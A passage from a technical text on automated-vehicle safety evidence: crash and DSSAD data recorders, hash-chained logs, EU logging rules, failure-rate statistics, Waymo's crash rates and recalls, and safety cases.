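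Chen and Hynd expect manufacturers to have to keep relevant data for a defined period. Germany's road traffic law, for example, has since 2017 set a period of six months for records of who was in control, or three years if the car was in an accident. The memory has to be large enough to cover the period even when faults generate far more entries than usual. Suppose a recorder holds 5,000 events and overwrites the oldest first. At 25 events a day it covers 200 days, but if a loose connector causes a fault to be logged ten times a minute, those entries fill the whole memory in a little over eight hours. Designers can prevent this by storing repeated faults as one entry with a count.

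The version of the access guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs allows manufacturers to store the data in the vehicle or elsewhere, but the data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, so that investigators do not depend on the manufacturer's equipment. Vehicles with manual controls would also show on their display when a feature was switched on and off, though access to the exact times would be restricted to protect personal data.

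These rules do not automatically apply in the US. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the relevant agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the global regulation, but can decline if it gives reasons.

### Why cars cannot record everything

A camera with 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, 12 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second produces

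3,840 × 2,160 × 1.5 bytes × 30 = 373 MB per second.

Suppose a car has eight of these cameras and four lidars, and each lidar measures two million points a second at 16 bytes per point. The cameras produce 2,986 MB per second and the lidars 128 MB, for a total of 3.1 GB. At ten hours of driving a day, one car would produce 112 TB daily and a fleet of 1,000 cars would produce 112,000 TB.

A flight data recorder that records 1,024 twelve-bit words a second needs 138 MB to store 25 hours of data. The car's sensors produce that much in less than a twentieth of a second.

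If video compression shrinks the images by a factor of 50 and the lidar data stays unchanged, the car's output falls to 188 MB per second, or 6.8 TB in ten hours. That is still too much to keep or send over a mobile network every day. A 14-second recording takes 2.6 GB, which a car can easily store. To capture the 7 seconds before a trigger, the car only needs to keep overwriting a 1.3 GB buffer.

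*AV Data Recorder and DSSAD Hardware*, a design guide on a personal website, recommends separate recorders for the DSSAD record and for the bulk sensor data that engineers use to improve the system. The small DSSAD record should survive even if the bulk data recorder fails or runs out of space.

Simple measurements need so little storage that recorders can cover a longer period or take them more often. According to GlobalAutoRegs, industry associations have proposed that crash recorders keep drowsiness warnings from the last 600 seconds before a collision and distraction warnings from the last 240. Tiredness builds up over minutes, and a 7-second video might show only a driver with closed eyes. Manufacturers and regulators disagreed about how often crash recorders should take measurements, according to notes from March 2026 summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers objected to the burden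 of ten measurements a second, but regulators wanted that rate for reconstructing accidents, and the group chose it over two a second. At 130 km/h, a car travels 18 m between measurements at the lower rate and 3.6 m at the higher one.

### What a trigger misses

Selective recording works only if the car detects that something has happened. When the Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian, its software misclassified the collision. If the recording trigger relies on the car's software and that software misses a collision altogether, the car saves no images of it. An independent trigger, such as an accelerometer or a microphone on the bumper, reduces this risk, although a light impact may be hard to tell from a pothole.

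Collision triggers also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a collision, such as when the Waymo car passed a loading school bus in Austin. Near misses are more common than collisions, so they could reveal a weakness earlier. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a European Commission proposal from November 2025 for a trigger based on time to collision, and a position paper on the idea by carmakers and suppliers. By March 2026 the drafting group had left near misses to a second phase of work and still wanted to clarify the concept and its safety benefit.

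The difficulty is easy to see in the formula:

time to collision = gap / closing speed.

A car 10 m behind a braking lorry and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of one second. On a narrow country road, an oncoming car 30 m away with a closing speed of 28 m/s has almost the same time to collision, 1.1 seconds, but passes safely in its own lane. A recorder triggered at 1.5 seconds would save data from both events. Adding the predicted paths would remove many false triggers, but those predictions come from the same software that investigators want to check. The trigger would also fail for a cyclist the car has not detected, because the car cannot calculate a time to collision.

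An operator can estimate what its triggers miss by also saving clips at random, regardless of what the software detected. Ten random 14-second clips per car cover only 0.4 percent of a ten-hour day, but across 1,000 cars they add up to 39 hours of driving a day. Reviewers can check a sample of these clips for missed pedestrians or red lights, though they will still miss rare failures.

### Getting events in the right order

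A car contains many computers, each with its own clock. A clock that runs fast by 50 parts in a million gains 0.18 seconds in an hour, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.5 m in 0.18 seconds. An investigator who combines logs from two computers whose clocks disagree may wrongly conclude that the car began to brake before it detected a cyclist.

Computers can measure the difference between their clocks by sending messages in both directions. Suppose computer A sends a message when its clock reads 100 ms, and B receives it when B's clock reads 305 ms. B replies at 310 ms on its clock, and A receives the reply at 115 ms on its own. On these clocks, the trip to B took 205 ms and the trip back took −195 ms. If the messages took equally long both ways, B's clock is ahead by

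(205 − (−195)) / 2 = 200 ms,

and each trip really took (205 + (−195)) / 2 = 5 ms. B can then correct its clock. The standard IEEE 802.1AS uses exchanges of this kind to synchronise devices on a vehicle's network. If one direction is slower, the result is off by half the difference between the two trip times.

Synchronised clocks help only if the log records the right times. If the network takes 80 ms to process an image, the log must record both when the camera took the image and when the result appeared. If it has only the result time, every detection will seem to show the road as it was 80 ms after the image was taken.

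### Replaying the failure

A log of outputs shows what the software did, but usually not why. For example, a log might record a cyclist with confidence 0.92, then a cyclist with confidence 0.31, then no object. The same entries could result from glare that was rare in the training data, a flipped bit or a programming mistake.

Investigators can learn more by replaying the recorded sensor data through the same software. If confidence falls to 0.31 in the replay too, a temporary hardware fault is unlikely, but if it stays at 0.92, the hardware may be at fault. They can then change one thing at a time, for example by removing the glare from the image, and see whether the network finds the cyclist.

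The replay has to match the original conditions closely:

- It needs the same software, weights, map, calibration and settings. It also needs the same type of chip and a fixed order of calculation, because rounding can otherwise change the result.
- It has to start from the same internal state. A tracker in the car may have followed the cyclist for 20 seconds, while a 14-second clip starts with an empty tracker. The car can solve this by saving the tracker's memory at the start of each clip.
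- It needs the same images. Lossy compression changes pixel values, and the car's network may have received the images before compression.
- It has to deliver the data in the same order and with the same delays. If a radar message arrived late in the car, it has to arrive late in the replay.

Investigators can check the replay against the logged outputs. They can reasonably trust it if it reproduces every logged detection. If the replay first differs from the log at the fourth frame, for example, they know where to look for a missing input.

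Even an exact replay of recorded data is valid only until the point where the car would have acted differently. If a modified network brakes one second earlier, the images recorded after that point no longer show what the car's camera would have seen, so investigators need a simulator for the rest.

### Exposing changes to a log

The record may determine who pays damages, so people have reasons to change it. A hash chain makes changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit number. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash.

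The algorithm is short:

1. Set the starting hash h₀ to an agreed value, such as zero.
2. For each new entry i, calculate hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, contentsᵢ), where H is the hash function and the contents include the time and a sequence number.
3. Store the contents together with hᵢ₋₁ and hᵢ.
4. To check the log, recalculate every hash from the start and compare it with the stored one.

A reader can follow this by hand with a toy hash function. Each entry's number is its time in seconds multiplied by ten, plus a code for the event (1 for switching on the ADS, 2 for a takeover request, 3 for a collision). The entry's hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the entry's number and dividing by 997.

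| Entry | Contents | Number | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ADS on at 5 s | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| 2 | Takeover request at 870 s | 8,702 | 51 | 313 |
| 3 | Collision at 876 s | 8,763 | 313 | 520 |

For the second entry, 31 × 51 + 8,702 is 10,283, which leaves a remainder of 313.

The driver had six seconds between the request and the collision. Suppose someone at the manufacturer changes the time of the request to 860 seconds, so that she seems to have had 16. The entry's number becomes 8,602 and its hash should now be 213, but the log still contains 313. If the forger corrects that hash, the third entry's hash should be 411, but the log still contains 520. The forger has to recalculate every later hash to make the log consistent again.

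A computer can do this in moments, so the chain alone does not stop anyone who can rewrite the whole log. The protection comes from lodging the latest hash with an outsider, such as a regulator or an insurer. If the outsider holds 520 and the forged log ends in 411, the forgery is obvious. The outsider learns nothing about the trip from the number. (With a real hash function, at least. The toy one is easy to fool, because adding 997 to an entry's number leaves its hash unchanged.)

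Deleting the end of a log is even easier than editing it. If someone deletes the collision entry, the remaining two entries have the hashes 51 and 313, and every check succeeds. Only someone who holds the hash 520 can tell that an entry is missing. If the car last sent a hash to the outsider after the takeover request, the outsider holds 313 and can't detect the deletion. A car should therefore send a new hash as soon as a trigger fires, as well as at regular intervals. A crash that destroys the antenna can prevent the car from sending that hash, which is a reason to also keep a copy in protected write-once memory.

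Overwriting old entries removes the start of the chain, so a checker needs a trusted hash from just before the oldest surviving entry. Privacy law may also require someone to erase an image from the middle. If the chain stores only the image's hash, the image can be deleted without breaking the chain, though the remaining hash will show that an image once existed.

These protections do not make the entries accurate. If a faulty sensor reports 50 km/h when the car is travelling at 70 km/h, the chain preserves the error. It also cannot reveal an event that the software never logged.

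### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets general logging duties for high-risk AI systems, the category with the strictest requirements short of a ban. This category includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and supervise its operation. Article 12 does not specify which data fields most systems must record, and it does not require a hash chain.

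Article 19 covers the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and Article 26 covers the deployer, such as a grid operator that uses it. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the supplier of a grid-control system stores the logs on its own servers, the operator may have no logs to keep, so it should secure access to them in the contract. Six months may also be too short for a fault that develops slowly. An operator who finds in December that a model's forecasts of winter demand became less accurate in February will need logs going back ten months.

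These articles do not directly apply to cars, aircraft, trains or marine equipment. The Act leaves the details to each sector's own laws. When the EU adds rules on AI to those laws, it must take the Article 12 requirement into account, but not the retention duties in Articles 19 and 26. For cars, the DSSAD rules are much more specific.

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, is meant to provide common requirements and a shared structure for log entries. It reached the formal draft stage in 2025. A common structure would help an investigator compare logs from two suppliers in the same plant, but it cannot determine which events matter for a particular reactor or robot.

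### Who holds the data

Even a perfect log is of little use to someone who cannot get access to it. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was looking for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

According to evidence in the lawsuit that followed, the car sent a package of video and other data about the collision to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have the data. An expert for the plaintiffs eventually recovered traces from the car's computer showing that Tesla had received the package. Tesla then found it and denied having hidden it deliberately. The plaintiffs used the data to reconstruct what the car had detected before the crash.

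In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible, making it liable for about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla had said it would appeal. The verdict concerned the design of Autopilot and Tesla's warnings about it, so it does not decide who owns a car's data. But the case shows how a family can depend on a company to search its own servers for evidence against it.

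The DSSAD rules would only partly solve this. A standard interface lets investigators read the data in the car, but the manufacturer still controls any data it stores elsewhere. If the car had sent a hash of the package to a third party, the plaintiffs could have proved from the start that the data had existed, but they would still have needed a court to make Tesla hand it over.

Under a 2015 US law, the data in a crash recorder belongs to the car's owner, but the law does not mention DSSADs or company servers. In the EU, the Data Act gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate, with exceptions for trade secrets and for information that a company derives from the data through further analysis. Investigators need the list of objects that a neural network detected, but it is unclear whether that list counts as data or as derived information.

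### Privacy and trade secrets

Carmakers have their own objections to wide access to recorded data. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers that sell in the US, told NHTSA that the draft global regulation gave "authorized entities" access without defining them or the legal process they would have to follow. It also objected to showing location data on the car's screen. It nevertheless urged the US to vote for the regulation.

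The privacy concern is well founded, because times and places of ADS use reveal where someone lives, works and sleeps, and a former partner who borrows the car could read them from the screen. The images also show passers-by who never agreed to be recorded. Short recordings limit the harm, since a car that saves 14 seconds around a collision keeps far less footage of the street than one that saves the whole trip. Access can also depend on need. An owner may only need to know when the ADS was on, while a crash investigator also needs the images.

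The trade-secret argument is weaker for the DSSAD record than for the software. A list of detected objects and a few seconds of video show how a car behaved on a public road but reveal little about how to build one. An exact replay, however, needs the manufacturer's software and weights. The alliance asks for confidentiality agreements, redacted public versions and disclosure of no more than the safety assessment requires. Investigators could accept most of these conditions if they could run the replay themselves on the manufacturer's premises and compare the software's hash with the one the car logged at the time of the crash.

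The alliance also warns that safety cases, incident reports and DSSAD data together would expose manufacturers to heavy legal burdens in the US, where parties to a lawsuit can demand a wide range of documents. It wants protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions in court. There is a case for this protection, because engineers who fear a lawsuit may stop writing down their doubts. That reasoning does not extend to the recording of the crash itself, without which an injured person may be unable to prove what the car did and a manufacturer may be unable to prove that its car behaved well.

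## Measuring failure rates before and after release

Engineers have to count failures over many hours or miles to find out how often a whole fleet fails, because the record of a crash can show only what one car did on one day. The worst failures are so rare that testers may never see one.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for N hours without a failure is e^(−λN). Engineers who have seen no failure in N hours can reject, with 95 percent confidence, every rate at which such a clean run would have had less than a 5 percent chance. The highest rate they cannot reject satisfies

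e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / N ≈ 3/N.

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system's true failure rate could still be as high as three in 1,000 hours. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, but a test of that length isn't enough to show it.

Supporting the aircraft target of one failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand test rigs running in parallel would need about 342 years, and strictly speaking, any change to the software would restart the count.

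In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. Crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles

without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. If one person dies during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the distance grows to 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

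These distances also assume that test conditions resemble those in service. A fleet could drive 275 million miles on dry suburban streets without showing how often it would fail in snow.

### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually have some evidence about a system before they test it. Two papers from 1993 explain why this evidence does less to shorten the test than one might hope.

NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing each of two redundant programs separately may be feasible, but the failure rate of the pair also depends on how often both fail together. Measuring that takes as long as testing the pair directly.

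Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayesian inference, in which an observer gives each possible failure rate a prior probability and then adjusts it according to how well that rate fits the test results. If the observer starts with no preference among the rates and sees t hours without a failure, the estimated chance of surviving another T hours is t / (t + T), so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is only 50%.

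A more confident observer can draw a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion depends on what she believed before the test. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that a system fails once in a billion hours, and allows a 10 percent chance that it fails once in 100,000 hours. At the higher rate, the probability of 500,000 hours without a failure is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 percent. After such a test, her confidence in the lower rate rises to 99.9 percent.

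If the alternative is instead one failure in 10 million hours, the same test would succeed 95 percent of the time even at that rate, so her confidence rises only from 90 to 90.4 percent. The failure rate she expects is still about ten times the target. Testing therefore does little to distinguish an excellent system from a good one, though it can rule out a terrible one.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that an observer can reach extreme confidence in a system through testing only if they were nearly that confident beforehand. A mathematical proof about a small backup controller might justify that much prior confidence. The record of an earlier version is weaker support for a neural network, since retraining can change the network's behaviour on any input.

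This is a strong practical reason to put a verified component around a learned one. If the backup can carry most of the burden, the network may only need to fail less than once in 10,000 hours. The rule of three then asks for 30,000 clean hours, which 100 cars driving ten hours a day complete in a month. (The engineers still have to show that the backup works when the network fails, for the reason Butler and Finelli gave.)

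### Scenario tests and importance sampling

Most miles are uneventful, so developers also test chosen situations, called scenarios. A scenario describes a situation, such as another car cutting in, and the quantities that can vary in it. In this example, they are the gap between the cars, their difference in speed, how sharply the other car moves over, the grip of the road and the light. Ten values for each of these five quantities give 100,000 versions. A simulator can run them all, while a test track can cover a few dozen.

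To estimate how often the car crashes in cut-ins, engineers have to weight each simulated version by how often it occurs on the road, because drivers leave large gaps far more often than tiny ones. A car that passes 99.9 percent of the versions therefore does not necessarily crash in one cut-in out of 1,000. Engineers could instead sample situations at their natural frequencies, but the simulator would then spend nearly all its time on easy ones.

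Importance sampling avoids the waste. The simulator draws dangerous situations much more often than they occur, and the calculation corrects for it afterwards:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that end in a crash.

Here n is the number of runs, p(xᵢ) is how often situation xᵢ occurs on the road and q(xᵢ) is how often the simulator draws it.

Suppose the lorry ahead brakes violently in one encounter out of 10,000, and the car crashes in 1 percent of those cases and never otherwise. The true rate is one crash in a million encounters. If the simulator makes the lorry brake violently as rarely as it does in reality, it needs 100 million runs to produce 100 crashes. If it makes the lorry brake violently in half of all runs, it needs only 20,000. Each crash is then given a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 to correct for the extra braking. The estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002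 / 20,000, or one in a million, from 5,000 times fewer runs.

In 2023 Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues used machine learning to find the dangerous moments in driving, and reported that their simulated traffic tested a car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than natural driving would. The method still depends on knowing how often events occur in real traffic. If lorries actually brake violently in one encounter out of 1,000, the estimate above is ten times too low. The method also misses failures in situations the simulator never generates, which may be the important ones for a learned component.

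### Testing the simulator

A simulated result is only as reliable as the simulator, so engineers have to test the simulator too. They choose scenarios they can stage safely, predict the outcomes in simulation, and then drive the same scenarios on a track to check the predictions.

Suppose the simulated car stops 0.8 m short of a dummy pedestrian, but stopping positions on the track differ from the simulated ones by up to 1.1 m. The real car could then hit the dummy, so the engineers should count a simulated run as a pass only if the car stops more than 1.1 m short.

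A comparison of simulated and real tests also needs to cover the steps leading to the outcome, because errors can cancel out. A simulator may let the car detect the dummy 0.1 seconds too early, which shortens the stopping distance by 1.4 m at 50 km/h, and also make the brakes too weak, which adds the 1.4 m back. The simulated car then stops in the right place at 50 km/h but not at 80 km/h.

Camera images are the hardest part of a simulator to validate. A detector may miss computer-generated pedestrians more or less often than real ones. Engineers can rebuild real scenes in the simulator and check whether the detector makes the same mistakes on both versions, but the comparison covers only the kinds of scene they rebuilt. A simulator that matches track results in 200 ordinary braking tests may still model spray on a wet motorway inaccurately.

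According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, draft guidance for the 2026 UN rules on automated driving includes a framework for judging a simulator's credibility, alongside confirmatory tests. Japan's representative said in March 2026 that the rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring after release.

### Waymo's crash rates

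Monitoring after release has produced the largest body of evidence on driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
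|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions, and the intervals are calculated from those counts. The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not uncertainty in the human benchmark.

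The benchmark is more debatable. Waymo's researchers start from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same cities, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. For the injury comparison, they also assume that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, compared with 82 percent with it.

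The count of serious crashes is also sensitive to missing data. Waymo marks a case as unknown if it cannot obtain the police report in time. If two such cases turned out to be serious, the count would rise from three to five and the reduction would fall from 95 to 91 percent.

Waymo's staff publish the method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS's president concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

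Companies have to report bumps that an ordinary driver wouldn't report to the police, so the IIHS researchers read the reports and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported. According to Carrier Management (2026), they kept 22 percent of 736 crashes. Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo car, over about 50 million miles. This crash rate is 68 percent below the human rate, and the interval for the reduction is roughly 59 to 75 percent if we again treat the human rate as exact.

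Results differed widely between cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives crash rates below the human rate by 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, but 4 percent above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures can both be right because they cover different crashes over different periods, but they show how much a single percentage depends on what is counted.

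Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that the average for human drivers includes old cars and distracted drivers, so automatic emergency braking, which any new car can have, may explain much of Waymo's advantage. The objection is fair against the claim that Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a modern car, but it has less force against the claim that replacing average trips with Waymo trips would reduce injuries. Philip Koopman adds that such dashboards can serve as public relations and understate unusual incidents and traffic jams.

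### What the figures show about deaths

Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries. Its 271 million miles are too few to show from deaths alone that it does no worse than human drivers. At the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. By the rule of three, even with no deaths, Waymo would need 275 million miles to show that it does no worse.

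In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and one person died. The Waymo car was not to blame, but the crash counts in any comparison that ignores fault. With one death, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate is 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the national average. That average is a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes rural roads and motorways.

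The drop in serious injuries is good indirect evidence about deaths. If the same kinds of crash cause both, a fleet with a twentieth of the serious crashes probably causes fewer deaths too. The inference would fail if the software had a rare but unusually deadly fault of its own, such as driving at speed into a lane where people are working. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show what happens on freeways.

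### Reporting duties

In the US, these comparisons rely on crash reports that companies must file under a standing order NHTSA issued in 2021. Under the order's third amendment, which took effect in June 2025, companies must report a crash within five days if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and either someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist. They must report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

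The order does not require companies to report miles driven, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. Nobody outside a competitor with ten crashes can tell whether its cars are very safe or very dangerous. The order also covers only crashes, so companies do not have to report a car that drives past a loading school bus without hitting anyone.

The UN rules cover more, because manufacturers must also report failed fallbacks. The draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises includes report templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences". If regulators set those thresholds so that only collisions count as critical, the reports will arrive as late as the American ones.

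### Leading indicators and drift

Even in a large fleet, serious crashes are too rare to show quickly whether an update has made driving less safe. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. At its current crash rates, a fleet driving that much would have two or three injury crashes a week and one serious crash every five or six months. If an update made serious crashes five times as frequent, there would still be only about one a month, and Waymo might need several months to be sure that the rate had changed.

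Operators therefore watch leading indicators, more frequent events that tend to precede harm, such as hard braking, near misses, traffic violations, monitor alarms and requests for remote help. Suppose the fleet brakes hard 100 times per million miles, or about 385 times a week. A 20 percent rise adds 77 events a week, about four times the normal random variation, so operators can detect it within a week.

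An indicator such as hard braking is useful only as long as it rises and falls with the risk of a crash. If developers tune the software to brake less often, hard braking becomes less frequent whether or not the car is safer. They need to check periodically that places and situations with many near misses also have more crashes.

Indicators can also reveal drift, a gradual change in the conditions in which a learned component operates. The inputs may change, for example when a city installs a new kind of traffic cone. The correct response may also change while the inputs look the same, for example when a new law requires drivers to stop for a signal they could previously pass. The monitors that compare new images with the training data can detect only changes in the inputs. To detect a change in the correct response, someone has to check the car's actions against the current rules.

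A slow rise is hard to see from one day to the next. A cumulative sum, a method from factory quality control, adds up small excesses:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k).

Here xₜ is today's count and k is set slightly above the normal count. The operator investigates when S exceeds a chosen limit. Suppose a fleet normally has ten unnecessary stops a day, with k = 12 and a limit of 10. Counts of 11, 9, 14, 15, 16 and 15 give sums of 0, 0, 2, 5, 9 and 12, so the operator investigates on the sixth day. A rule that triggered only on a day with 20 or more stops would have missed the change.

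### The school bus recall

Waymo's own updates have caused more abrupt changes. On 20 August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

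NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's chronology. Field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the software reached most of the fleet. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) attributes the investigation to media reports. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

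Waymo's 12 citations came over about 50 days, or roughly one every four days. By the rule of three, about 13 days without a citation after the fix would show that the rate had fallen at all, and about 125 would show that it had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level. Waymo declared the recall 15 days after installing the fix everywhere. It may also have had good simulation results, but two weeks on the road could not have shown that the problem was solved.

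In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's fix for its school bus violations was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after the fix. At least one, the January 2026 case in Austin, involved a wrong answer from a remote assistant, which new driving software alone would not prevent. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if a police officer or a camera catches it.

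### Flooded streets and construction zones

When a fix takes time, a developer can narrow the operational design domain (ODD) in the meantime. Waymo did this in spring 2026 after its cars drove into flooded streets. NHTSA's recall acknowledgement describes an interim remedy of stricter weather limits and updated maps, which all affected cars had by 20 April. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May over the same problem, so the limits were apparently not strict enough.

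Freeway construction zones led to a longer series of restrictions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. One Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April passed signs for closed ramps in Phoenix and drove into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. The software failed to recognise the zone, or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards.

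Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and in June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

The 13 events happened on only three days, and the cars share their software, so the events are closer to three independent observations than to 13. A month without another event is therefore weak evidence that a fix works, especially if few cars meet an unusual closure in that month.

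On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, officers weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on so that crews ahead can clear debris or a crash.

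On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo also stopped commercial freeway trips in its other cities. On 19 November it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, and it was still working on the remedy.

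Waymo stressed that the encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. Its crash rates therefore do not include them. The department was judging the danger to construction workers, who have little protection from a fast-moving car, and it was entitled to act before one of them was hit. Similar events had followed two earlier rounds of corrections, so the ban seems justified even if Waymo's record on city streets is as good as the company claims.

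### Manually controlled junctions

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for junctions where a person directs traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article on a car-enthusiast site, gives details from the filing. On 8 May 2026 an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

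A human driver would have assumed that the instruction still applied. Software can do the same by storing the instruction, but developers then have to decide when it expires, since the officer may have left. Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

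### How to show that a fix works

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the June recall, Koopman questions how Waymo validates such corrections and asks how many others have failed unnoticed. He also wonders whether end-to-end machine learning has made faults harder to repair. The answer isn't clear from Waymo's filings, but the school bus fault arose when a new prediction method interacted with an old rule about giving way. Developers can look for such interactions by rerunning every earlier scenario after each update.

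California will lift its ban when Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work, including around construction zones and emergency vehicles. Total mileage would be a poor measure of whether they work, because most freeway miles contain no closed lane. If the cars meet 100 closures and handle all of them correctly, their error rate could still be as high as about one in 33, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. Waymo can stage many more closures on a test track, if it sets out the cones as irregularly as road crews do.

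## Safety cases and approval rules

Before California lifts its freeway ban, the Department of Motor Vehicles has to decide whether Waymo's corrections are good enough. Waymo can offer track tests, simulations and miles driven, but none of these is enough alone, and somebody has to explain how they fit together. In many industries that explanation is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require one, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025).

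### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the shuttle stops for pedestrians in its path". Evidence is anything relevant to the claim, such as test results, proofs or service records. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence makes the claim believable, and an assumption is a premise of the argument that is accepted without evidence. Counter-evidence is a result that makes the claim less believable, such as a near miss.

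The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to neglect. If a detector finds 9,990 of 10,000 pedestrians in photographs from a Californian summer, that is sound evidence, but it doesn't support a claim about snowy streets. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) therefore calls for the safety case for a low-speed automated vehicle to explain why its descriptions, analyses, test results and management records are, taken together, complete enough to support the overall claim.

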